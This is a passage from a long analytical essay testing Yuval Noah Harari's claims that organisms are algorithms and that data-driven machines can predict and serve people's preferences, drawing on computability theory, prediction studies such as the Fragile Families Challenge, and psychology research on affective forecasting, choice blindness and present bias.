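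Jaeger and his co-authors accept that result and say that Rosen's claim about computability seems to miss the point. They rely instead on what the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr calls the "starting problem", which is that the parts of a cell have to build one another physically, so none can begin work until the others exist. In lambda calculus the functions only refer to one another, and the computer that runs them already exists. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. By "non-computable" they mean that an algorithm cannot fully describe how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence, not that nobody can simulate one.

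This position is easier to defend than Rosen's, but weaker. A simulated cell does not make the computer it runs on, so calculating self-production is not the same as producing oneself. But this does not show that any step in a real cell's activity is impossible to calculate.

### Nicholson on organisms and machines

The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson rejects the comparison of organisms to machines without relying on a theorem. In "Organisms ≠ Machines" (2013), he grants that both work towards ends, but he argues that a machine serves somebody else's ends, while an organism's activity maintains the organism itself. A watch's gears exist before the watch is assembled and remain gears after it is taken apart, whereas an organism's parts develop within it and depend on it for their upkeep. An organism also keeps its organization while replacing much of its material.

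In "Is the Cell Really a Machine?" (2019), Nicholson adds evidence from cell biology. Much of a cell's internal scaffolding constantly dissolves and re-forms, unlike the rigid parts with fixed positions that engineers' diagrams suggest. Many proteins have no single stable shape and change which molecules they bind to. Random molecular motion drives some of the transport that textbooks attribute to tiny motors. Genetically identical cells in the same surroundings can behave differently.

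This is a good case against thinking of a cell as a clock or a factory, but a weaker one against thinking of it as an algorithm, because algorithms can run on parts that come and go and can include random steps, as the bacterium's procedure for tumbling does. Nicholson's points count most against the idea that an organism's material and upkeep are incidental, like the wood or plastic of an abacus.

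### Whether calculating a feeling is feeling it

Suppose a program uses the baboon's hormones, heart rate and nerve signals to calculate exactly how frightened the animal is. The program might print "87 out of 100" without anything in the computer being afraid. The philosopher John Searle made the general point in 1980 when he remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had similarly argued in 1714 that if a thinking machine were as large as a mill, a visitor could walk around inside and see parts pushing one another, but nothing that would explain a perception.

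These images are persuasive, but they don't settle the question. A visitor to an enlarged brain would also see only parts at work, yet brains do produce feelings. The rainstorm comparison assumes that feeling is like getting wet. If feeling is more like adding, the comparison fails, because a simulated calculator really does add. David Chalmers argued the opposite case in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). He imagined surgeons replacing a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on talking and acting as before, and Chalmers thought it implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing. If he is right, experience depends on how a brain is organized, not on what it is made of. Even so, a program's ability to estimate fear from a heart rate would be no reason to think that it feels fear.

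If the objection from experience is correct, an animal that feels is more than an algorithm, because something else could carry out the same steps and feel nothing. The animal's brain could still perform computations, and people could still predict when the animal will run from the lion. The objection hardly weakens Harari's forecasts, because he himself separates intelligence from consciousness, and a system could learn that the traveller hates early flights without ever feeling tired itself.

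### What the Church–Turing thesis implies

Defenders of computation often appeal to the Church–Turing thesis. In 1936 the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave an exact definition of calculation by rote. At the time, a "computer" was a person who followed written instructions with pencil and paper, and Turing described an idealized machine that could do the same job. The thesis is that such a machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure of this kind. As Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands explain, nobody can prove the thesis, because the everyday idea of a step-by-step procedure has no exact definition. The evidence for it is that all the general models of computation devised so far, from lambda calculus to cellular automata, can compute the same functions.

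The thesis is about procedures, so it does not imply that everything in nature follows one. That would require the stronger claim, also unproved, that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process does. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands offer a more biological reason to expect organisms to be computable. To stay alive, an organism has to change in the same way whenever it is in the same internal state and the same surroundings. An algorithm can describe these regularities as a table of states and transitions. The organism doesn't need to contain the table, because its physical structure produces the transitions.

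That is a good reason to think algorithms can describe much of what organisms do, but not that organisms implement them. As a steam engine speeds up, the weights on its governor swing outwards and close a valve. An engineer can calculate the governor's behaviour, but most people would say the governor itself merely swings. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take the same view of organisms. However, they also say that artificial computing devices are not really computational, because computation belongs to mathematics. By that standard a laptop is hardly more computational than a bacterium, so the disagreement is largely about the word "compute".

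They also conjecture that living things may exploit some small non-algorithmic element in nature. They argue that if all thought is computable, there is no gap in the chain of causes where anyone could really decide anything. Many philosophers would reject that premise, because they think a decision can be a person's own even if an unbroken chain of causes led to it.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands cite work in which engineers used evolutionary search to design transistor circuits for controlling a robot. The circuits relied on physical quirks of the chip they had evolved on and worked much less well on another one. Attempts to reproduce their behaviour with an equivalent algorithm failed. This shows that a simplified model can leave out physical details that matter, but a more detailed model might succeed. The two researchers acknowledge that nobody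 has demonstrated undecidability, the kind of limit that Gödel and Turing found in mathematics, in the physical world.

### Relevance through unconventional computation

In another reply, a blog reviewer of *Naturalizing relevance realization* accepts much of what Jaeger and his co-authors say about organisms but rejects their idea of computation as too narrow. The reviewer defines computation more broadly, as any transformation of inputs into outputs by rules that may themselves change, with steps that need not happen one after another. The reviewer suggests that predictive processing, in which a system keeps correcting its expectations against what it senses, could track relevance as it changes. The reviewer also suggests that "communicating X-machines", simple machines that run in parallel and exchange messages, could replace Rosen's circular definitions and avoid an infinite regress.

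Parallel machines and changing rules are useful, but a Turing machine can simulate them, so they don't go beyond ordinary computation. If they can handle relevance, Jaeger and his co-authors are wrong that algorithms cannot. The reviewer doesn't draw that conclusion and instead calls life "hypercomputational", meaning it does something no Turing machine can do. Nobody has built a device with that ability or shown that a cell has it. If life did need this ability, living things would not be algorithms in the usual sense. The reviewer accepts that relevance realization is non-algorithmic under conventional computation, and so still describes life as computation but gives up the claim that organisms are algorithms.

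### Which claims about organisms survive

Jaeger, Rubin and other critics of the claim that an algorithm can simulate an organism accept that computers can reproduce aspects of living things. They deny only that a simulation could capture everything. Neither side has shown whether a complete simulation is possible in principle.

The claim that organisms implement computations still holds for particular mechanisms, such as the bacterium's comparison of present and past conditions. The argument about relevance doesn't affect that case, because the bacterium inherits what matters to it. For an animal's behaviour as a whole, the claim remains a research programme, because nobody has written out the steps of the computation or found the parts that carry them out.

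The claim that an organism is nothing more than an algorithm is the weakest. Neither Rosen nor the argument about relevance disproved it, but self-production is strong evidence against it, because a program can calculate how a cell mends its membrane without mending one. The objection from experience may be another reason to reject it. This counts against Harari's slogan taken literally, but most of his forecasts about machines don't depend on the slogan being literally true.

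## Why being an algorithm and being predictable are different things

Harari infers from the claim that organisms are algorithms that anyone with enough data can predict what a person will do. But forecasters fail to predict some processes that follow exact steps. The inference looks natural because a computer that runs the same program on the same input normally gives the same result. People also successfully forecast many things without knowing whether an algorithm produces them.

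### Programs that no general method can foresee

The simplest question about a program is whether it will ever stop. Running it and waiting is not a reliable test, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. A result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper is that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. The proof runs like this:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a checker. It reads the text of any program, together with an input, and always answers correctly whether the program will stop.
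2. Use the checker to write a new program called Contrary. Contrary reads a program's text and asks the checker what that program would do with its own text as input.
3. If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. Whatever the checker answers, Contrary does the opposite, so the checker is wrong and cannot exist as described.

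The proof shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, even when nothing is random and no data is missing. Any programmer can still see that a program that only prints one line will stop.

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies the result to decisions. The physicist Seth Lloyd considers "deciders", systems that answer yes or no by a process a computer could simulate. No general method can determine, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision and what the decision will be. Real deciders cannot deliberate forever, so Lloyd adds a version with a deadline, after which silence counts as no. A forecaster can then always find the answer by working through the decider's steps, but Lloyd shows that any general method must sometimes take more steps than the decider does. If a method always finished in time, a decider could run it on itself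 and then give the opposite answer.

Lloyd's theorem allows shortcuts for particular deciders, so his conclusion that "you can't short cut the decision making process" is stronger than what he proved. Someone who knows that a traveller has booked the cheapest flight to Madrid five times running can guess her sixth booking without repeating her deliberations. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so a faster computer could take more steps and still answer first. Lloyd also accepts that forecasters who tolerate some mistakes may find methods that fail less and less often. Harari's argument requires only that a machine do better than the average person, so this kind of unpredictability does little to weaken it.

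### How a tiny error takes over

Prediction can also fail in practice when a forecaster knows the steps exactly but the input only approximately. For example, one algorithm repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, and after 20 steps it gives 0.942. Starting from 0.300001, it gives 0.033 after 20 steps.

Trigonometry explains the difference. Every x between 0 and 1 equals sin²θ for some angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Because 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = sin²(2θ), each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Twenty steps multiply the error by 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, so an error of one millionth of the range grows to fill the whole range. Measuring the starting angle a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only about ten steps.

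A forecaster can still make useful long-run predictions, for example that about a fifth of the values will be above 0.9. But after 20 steps, a forecaster with a one-in-a-million error can say little about the next value beyond these long-run frequencies.

Many algorithms shrink errors instead of magnifying them. When a program averages a thousand measurements, an error in one of them barely changes the result. If people are algorithms, some of their decisions may magnify small differences while others smooth them out, and only observation can show which are which.

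### Predictions that fail when announced

Even a forecaster with perfect information can fail if the subject receives the forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When somebody feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. A few lines of code would be enough to build such a box. The forecaster may know everything about the box and have unlimited computing power, but any prediction given to the box will be false.

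The brain researcher Donald MacKay had made a related point about people in 1960. Suppose a scientist can read a woman's brain and work out what she is about to choose. If he tells her and she believes him, her brain is no longer in the state he based his prediction on. He might find a forecast that allows for her reaction and would come true if she believed it. MacKay argued that she would still not be wrong to reject it, because its truth depends on her believing it.

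A secret prediction avoids this problem. If someone else tells the box "green", the forecaster can write "red" on a hidden piece of paper and be right every time. Secrecy works less well against a subject who can calculate the forecast. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a subject who has the same information as the forecaster, works out the prediction and then defies it. Whether the forecast is right then depends partly on who calculates faster.

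Ismael thinks that this power to defy a forecast explains people's sense of freedom better than Lloyd's theorem does. Even if people could quickly predict their own decisions, they could look at the prediction and do something else. She adds that forecasts hardly affect the tides but strongly affect social life, where election forecasts influence who votes and investors act on one another's expectations.

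People can defy a prediction once they see it, but most have no wish to defy a booking site, so a traveller who sees her usual flight at the top of the list will probably book it. The problem is more serious for an adviser than for a seller. A shop can stock its warehouse using predictions its customers never see, but a machine that helps someone decide whether to marry has to reveal some of its predictions.

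### Predicting a habit without explaining it

Forecasters can also predict what a person will do without knowing how a person works. In 2010 Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and two colleagues at Northeastern University examined three months of mobile phone records from 50,000 people, which showed the phone mast nearest to each call. Their simplest forecast was that a person would be wherever he or she had most often been at that hour of the week. It was right about 70 per cent of the time overall and about 90 per cent at night. The forecast relies only on repetition, so it would work equally well if the critics were right that people are not algorithms.

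The study is better known for a higher figure, 93 per cent, which is a ceiling that the team calculated from the order and timing of people's movements. It measured how uncertain each person's next location was, given their past ones. The typical uncertainty was 0.8 bits, about the same as choosing among 1.74 equally likely places. If S is this uncertainty, N is the number of places a person visits and p is the best possible success rate, then

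S = H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1).

Here H(p) is the uncertainty about whether the forecast is right, and the other term is the uncertainty about where the person is if the forecast is wrong. For someone who visits 64 places, an S of 0.8 gives a p of about 0.93. The ceiling was above 80 per cent for everyone in the sample, including people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

Northeastern University's headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) is much broader than this result. The figure is an estimated ceiling on how accurately people's locations could be predicted, and the team built no system that reached it. Each phone mast covered about three square kilometres, so a correct forecast might identify the district somebody was in but not the shop, let alone the purchase. The phones also gave no location for about 70 per cent of the hours, so the team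 had to estimate the uncertainty from incomplete records. The ceiling assumes that the forecaster knows only past locations, so someone who could also read a person's diary might beat it.

The figure also depends on asking where people will be in the next hour. Someone who is at her desk at ten is likely to be there at eleven, so a forecaster can often succeed by predicting no change. *From A to B* (2016), which used satellite positioning data from 604 people in Copenhagen, notes that earlier ceilings above 90 per cent came from predicting the next time slot, which is a different task from predicting where people go when they move. A person's record is least informative when they do something for the first time. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, which followed more than 400 people, found that trips to new places and places that people visit only once are key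 limits on accuracy.

### Predicting how a life will go

The best-known test of longer forecasts is the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The organizers supplied 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. Entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, and whether the household had suffered eviction, material hardship, a parent's layoff or a parent's enrolment in job training. They built their models using the outcomes for half of the families, then predicted outcomes that the organizers had withheld for others.

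The organizers scored the 160 teams by R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with only four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth.

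To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divide the errors into learning error, which arises when a model misjudges the average outcome for children with the same recorded data, and irreducible error, which arises because children with the same data turn out differently. A better model can't remove irreducible error without new information.

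Some of that information did not yet exist when the children were nine. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades fell. Even a perfect model of Bella at nine could not have predicted her grades unless it also covered her father's health. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy called Charles, but he got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs. To predict such changes, a forecaster would need to simulate much of the person's surroundings as well as the person.

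More variables can even make forecasts worse. Each one may explain some differences between children, but it also multiplies the combinations a model must learn about. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues expect more accurate forecasts over very short periods, or when an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well. Both conditions help explain why hourly locations are much easier to predict than grades six years ahead.

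Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) found similar limits when they returned to the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62, but a model that knew only a child's sex and relative height at age nine did just as well. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same pattern in forecasts of scientists' careers, where the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a scientist's papers, looks highly predictable mainly because it accumulates over time.

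In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some entrants used a survey with 1,382 usable cases, and others used government registers covering about six million people. The best register model found 64 per cent of those who had a child, but only 55 per cent of the people it picked had one. The best survey model found 66 per cent, and about 91 per cent of the people it picked had a child. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey model's figures, but the register model also did worse when both were tested on the same people.

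The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have children. On the F1 score, which combines the two percentages and has a maximum of 1, a model that used only these intentions scored 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the best survey model and 0.59 for the best register model. Chance in conception and pregnancy also limits how accurate predictions can be. Sivak and colleagues estimated that even a forecaster who knew everyone's age, partnership status and firm intentions would score no higher than 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the sample and on how many births result from failed contraception.

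Neither study rules out better forecasts. Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest methods. The Dutch entries included a language model and another system trained on life histories. Neither beat simpler models, but both date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. Better software would reduce learning error, but it would still lack information about events that have yet to happen. Many of these outcomes are also not the person's own choices. An employer decides on a layoff and a landlord on an eviction, so low scores for predicting such events are weak evidence of how well a machine could predict someone's taste in books.

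### Where the second step still holds

Whether enough data makes people predictable depends on what "enough" means. If it means all the data needed for the prediction, including every future event that will affect the person, the claim is nearly true by definition. But much of what happens to people over several years can't be predicted from the data a company could collect today. This would be so even if people are algorithms, because an algorithm's output depends on inputs that the company may not have.

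Harari could drop the premise about organisms and rely on the track record of actual forecasts. That would support a narrower claim, that data can predict what people do when they have done it often before, the forecast is for the near future, and they have no reason to defy it. The traveller's next flight to Madrid meets these conditions, but Harari's example of a man who asks Google whether to marry his boyfriend does not. In the American study, the most predictable of the 484 outcomes was whether a child's main caregiver was married to the other parent, probably because the earlier surveys had recorded whether they were already married. No such record exists for the man in Harari's example.

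## How well people know and serve their own preferences

Harari's third claim compares a machine with the person it serves, so it depends on how well people know and serve their own preferences unaided. The traveller flying to Madrid needs three abilities, which can fail separately. She has to predict how she will feel at the airport at six in the morning. She has to know why she chose the early flight last time if she wants to explain her taste to an assistant. She also has to choose in line with her own aims, rather than keep buying a flight that leaves her tired on a Friday she wants to enjoy.

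### Forecasting a feeling

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. Their best-known finding is the impact bias, a tendency to expect events to affect one's feelings more strongly, or for longer, than they do. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson did much of the early work, including *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), in which students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a breakup also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and their average forecast was 3.89. Students who had broken up with someone in the past two months rated themselves at 5.42 on average, slightly above the 5.27 of those who had never had a breakup.

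Two explanations for why people mispredict their feelings have strong support. First, people focus on the event and overlook what else will be happening in their lives. In Wilson and Gilbert's (2005) example, football fans imagine a victory but not the deadlines they will face at work. Second, people make themselves feel better about painful events by reinterpreting them ("he was never right for me"), and they don't foresee that they will do this.

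The breakup study compared some people's forecasts with other people's reports. Only 36 participants had broken up recently, and some of them had presumably ended the relationship themselves. Being refused tenure, a permanent university post, is a cleaner case because almost nobody wants it. Junior professors expected their happiness to average 3.42 over the five years after a refusal. Those who had actually been refused reported 4.71, but there were only seven of them. Some forecasts were accurate. Single students expected their happiness to be 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships reported 5.91 or 5.71, depending on how long they had been together.

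Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that much of the bias comes from how researchers ask. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they are asked how happy they are in general, without any mention of the event. Before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine and colleagues had students predict their feelings about each possible result. Among students who were asked afterwards about their general happiness, the forecasts had been too extreme. But among those asked how happy they felt about Barack Obama's victory, his opponent's supporters had forecast accurately, and his own supporters were slightly happier than they had expected. In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of the students who received the "general" question thought it was about their feelings towards the election result.

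The correlation between the students' forecasts and their later feelings was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one, where 1 would be perfect. The higher figure slightly overstates how well the students knew themselves, because the sample included supporters of both sides and most people can easily predict that they will be disappointed if the other side wins.

Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. When general happiness was measured after a delay, forecasts overshot it by 0.8 standard deviations, a large gap. For feelings about the event itself, the gap was 0.37 standard deviations after a delay and about zero right after the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis had omitted many contrary studies and miscoded others, and that its conclusion did not hold once these errors were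 corrected.

Later evidence suggests that each side was right about a different kind of forecast. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, studied 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 election. People predicted how intensely they would feel about the event better than how often they would feel that way or how the event would affect their mood. The error about mood grew with time. Someone considering a move abroad mostly needs the forecasts that people make badly, because the move will affect her mood on thousands of ordinary days.

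But exaggerated forecasts need not lead to bad choices. Suppose the traveller expects to rate a weekend in Madrid at 9 and one in Leeds at 7, but would actually rate them at 7 and 5. Both forecasts were too high, but she was still right to choose Madrid. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) distinguishes the gap between predicted and actual feelings from the correlation between them, and notes that researchers have studied the gap more. A meta-analysis that Levine and colleagues cite found an average correlation of only 0.28. But such correlations usually show whether the people who expect to be happiest are the happiest, while a good choice requires one person to rank her own options correctly.

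### Asking someone who has been there

If people go wrong by imagining events badly, they might do better by asking someone who has experienced them. Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues tested this in "The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice" (2009). Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Some saw his photograph and a short profile. Others saw only the enjoyment score that another woman had given after her date with him. Seeing the other woman's score reduced the average error by 49 per cent, according to TIME (2009). Even so, 84 per cent of the women thought a profile would be the better guide to a future date. In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel about an unflattering personality assessment. Seeing another student's reaction reduced the error by 63 per cent compared with reading the assessment itself.

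The dating result comes from only 25 women. It may also overstate the benefit. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* explains that every woman saw both kinds of information before her date. If seeing a stranger's high score made the date more enjoyable, that would inflate the apparent accuracy of forecasts based on the score.

The researchers' main caveat, quoted in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009), is that a stranger's report predicts enjoyment better than imagination when people's tastes differ little and their imagination errs a lot, but worse when tastes differ a lot and imagination errs little. Nobody knows which situation is more common in everyday life. Most people might enjoy a date with a charming man, but another passenger's cheerful report of a 6 a.m. flight is little use to someone who sleeps badly. *Predicting what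 we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) later found that a stranger's reaction can be as useful as a friend's. On marriage, Gilbert told TIME that only someone who had been married to the same partner could really help, and then doubted even that, because he was "quite different" with his second wife than with his first.

The experiment partly supports Harari, because a company with millions of customer ratings can supply strangers' reports in bulk. But the women's forecasts improved because they learned something about the man. This didn't require anyone to know more about the women than they knew themselves, or to read their hearts or brains.

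### Explaining a choice

People also make mistakes about why they chose something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause.

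Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in a 2014 review that the shoppers may have been telling the truth. People tend to inspect such a row from left to right. If each pair seemed at least as good as the one before, a shopper could prefer the last pair because of its apparent quality. Position would then have influenced her judgement of quality, but quality would still have been her reason for choosing.

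In the choice blindness experiments, psychologists asked people to explain choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed students pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one. According to the University of Central Florida's online textbook *Thinking and Intelligence*, the 120 students noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps immediately and voiced suspicion about roughly another 10 per cent later. For the remaining swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. One student said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

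The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. In Hall's *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), people chose between two jams or two teas. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the jars and asked people to sample their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

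Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found that people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported the swap. They conclude that people detect the swaps but hesitate to mention them. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Johansson, however, told the British Psychological Society (BPS) that interviews after the original experiment showed that the students had not simply been afraid to speak up. A widening pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed the swap either, but the new results suggest that the 13 per cent figure understates how often people register one.

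Taken at face value, choice blindness shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what led to a choice. This is a problem for any system that learns what people want from the reasons they give. The finding doesn't show that people choose badly, because the students may have picked the faces they liked.

### Choosing against one's own aims

Someone who correctly predicts her feelings can still act against her own plans. Economists call the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now present bias. Suppose a man counts a pound today at its full value and a pound on any later date at 80 pence. Offered £100 today or £110 tomorrow, he compares £100 with £88 and takes the £100. Offered £100 in 30 days or £110 in 31 days, he compares £80 with £88 and prefers to wait. But if he can choose again on day 30, he will take the £100 because it is then available immediately, although he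 has learned nothing new.

In "Paying Not to Go to the Gym" (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 per visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Software with access to the gym's attendance records could probably have predicted their visits better than they did. But some members may have known they would be tempted to stay at home, and chosen the flat fee so that the price of a visit wouldn't discourage them from going. In the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered bank customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or target they had set, and 28 per cent accepted.

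People's choices about risk can also conflict with one another, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) used a simple version of his problem with two pairs of options:

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | Safer (80%) |
| Second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | Riskier (65%) |

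The standard theory of rational choice multiplies the value of each prize by its probability. Someone who takes the certain 3,000 must therefore value it at more than 0.8 times the value of 4,000. Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × value of 3,000 > 0.20 × value of 4,000,

so the same person should take the safer option in the second pair as well. Many people do the opposite.

The conflict is easier to see if the second pair is described as a two-stage game. A player first has a 75 per cent chance of being knocked out with nothing. If she survives, she gets either 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but she must choose between them before the game starts. The overall odds are the same as in the second pair, yet when Kahneman and Tversky described the game this way, 78 per cent of people chose the 3,000. People's preferences depended on how the experimenters described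 the same odds.

The choices in the table are less clearly a mistake. Allais thought it reasonable to value certainty for its own sake. Leonard Savage, the statistician who contrasted small and large worlds, made the inconsistent choices when Allais presented him with a similar problem. He then thought it over, decided he had made an error and changed one of his choices. His reflective preference differed from the one his first answers revealed, but other people think the problem through and keep their original answers.

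### How strong the case against people is

Some of these findings have held up better than others. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced 94 per cent of the results, though often in weaker form. But Christina McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) argued that pairs like those in the table can mislead, because people don't always answer the same question the same way, and this inconsistency can look like a systematic reversal. When they asked 900 people to put values on gambles instead, they found no systematic reversal. Evidence for present bias also depends on the task. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) found little of it in choices about when to receive money, but considerably more in choices about when to do tedious work.

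Experience changes choices too. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) gave people the gambles in the table with much smaller prizes. Of those who read the odds, 36 per cent took the 80 per cent chance of the larger prize over the certain smaller one, compared with 88 per cent of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes. The second group was still inconsistent, since only 44 per cent of them took the riskier option in the second pair. But experiments with printed odds are a poor guide to what people do after practice. The traveller gets feedback on early flights every month, whereas few people marry often enough to learn much from repetition.

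People also know things about themselves that no company has recorded. The traveller may be planning to resign, in which case her record of monthly flights would no longer predict her travel. In the Dutch study of births, the survey's main advantage over the government registers was that it recorded people's stated intentions. A system can use such knowledge only if people share it, and they often struggle to put what they want into instructions.

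The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a broader defence in "The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics" (2018). He accuses researchers of seeing biases where there are none, and argues that many supposed errors are sensible rules for a world in which nobody knows the odds. One such rule is to divide money equally among the available investments. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared it with 14 sophisticated methods on seven data sets, and none consistently did better. Those methods have to estimate future returns from past ones, and the errors in their estimates cancelled out the gains from calculating the ideal mix.

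Gigerenzer also thinks researchers should test whether a way of choosing works, not whether it is consistent. In 2016 he, Hal Arkes and Hertwig reported little evidence that inconsistent choices leave people worse off. This is a good reply to the Allais problem, where the inconsistency may do no harm, but not to the gym contracts, where people lose money. Gigerenzer's argument also doesn't show that people will outperform machines, because software can follow simple rules too.

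### Where the person has the last word

If the traveller says at the departure gate that she feels exhausted, nobody is better placed to know. She might choose the wrong word or mistake hunger for a bad mood, but an outsider would need many such reports from her and others to recognize the mistake. The body sensors that Harari imagines would also depend on such reports. A racing pulse can come from fear, delight or climbing stairs, and engineers can find out which only by comparing sensor readings with what people say they feel.

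Her forecast of how the next flight will feel has no such authority, because her own report on the day can prove it wrong. If a system predicts that report more accurately than she does, its forecast is better by her own standard. Her explanation of why she booked the flight is a claim about causes, and a booking site could test it by changing the price or the order in which it lists flights. She remembers thoughts that the site has no record of, but she may be wrong about which of them led her to book.

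Neither test settles what she would want on reflection. She might find a journey to visit a dying friend exhausting and miserable throughout, and still be sure she was right to go.

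## How a system learns one person's preferences

A booking site has to learn a traveller's preferences from what it can record, which doesn't include how tired she feels at the airport or what she would want after careful thought. Its software collects data about her, fits a model to the data and uses the model to predict her next choice. It can lose information at each of these stages.

### What the data leave out

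Clicks, purchases and past bookings are evidence of revealed preferences. Ratings, reviews, instructions and interview answers are stated preferences. Most services rely mainly on behaviour, because people produce behavioural records without extra effort. The film site MovieLens asked members on its home page how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and members ignored 98.8 per cent of the three million prompts (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *You Know What You Will Like*, 2026).

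Behavioural records also have gaps. A booking shows that the traveller preferred one flight to the others she noticed, but the site may not know which ones she noticed. People mostly rate films they chose to watch because they expected to enjoy them, so the ratings contain little information about the films they avoid. Each company also has records of only part of a person's life. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) points out that only the user can combine her records from different services. The booking site has a record of her flights, for example, but her calendar may show why she took them.

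### Scoring two flights

A choice model turns such records into a prediction. A simple one gives each option a score by multiplying its features by weights, which represent how much the person cares about each feature, and adding up the results. Suppose the traveller is planning a longer trip and has two flights to choose from. Flight A costs $600 and has a nine-hour layover. Flight B costs $750 and has no layover. If her weights are −1 for every $100 and −0.3 for every hour of layover, the scores are

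U_A = (−1 × 6) + (−0.3 × 9) = −8.7

U_B = (−1 × 7.5) + (−0.3 × 0) = −7.5.

B has the higher score, but people don't always choose the option that scores higher. The logit model, a standard tool in economics, converts the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(U_B − U_A))).

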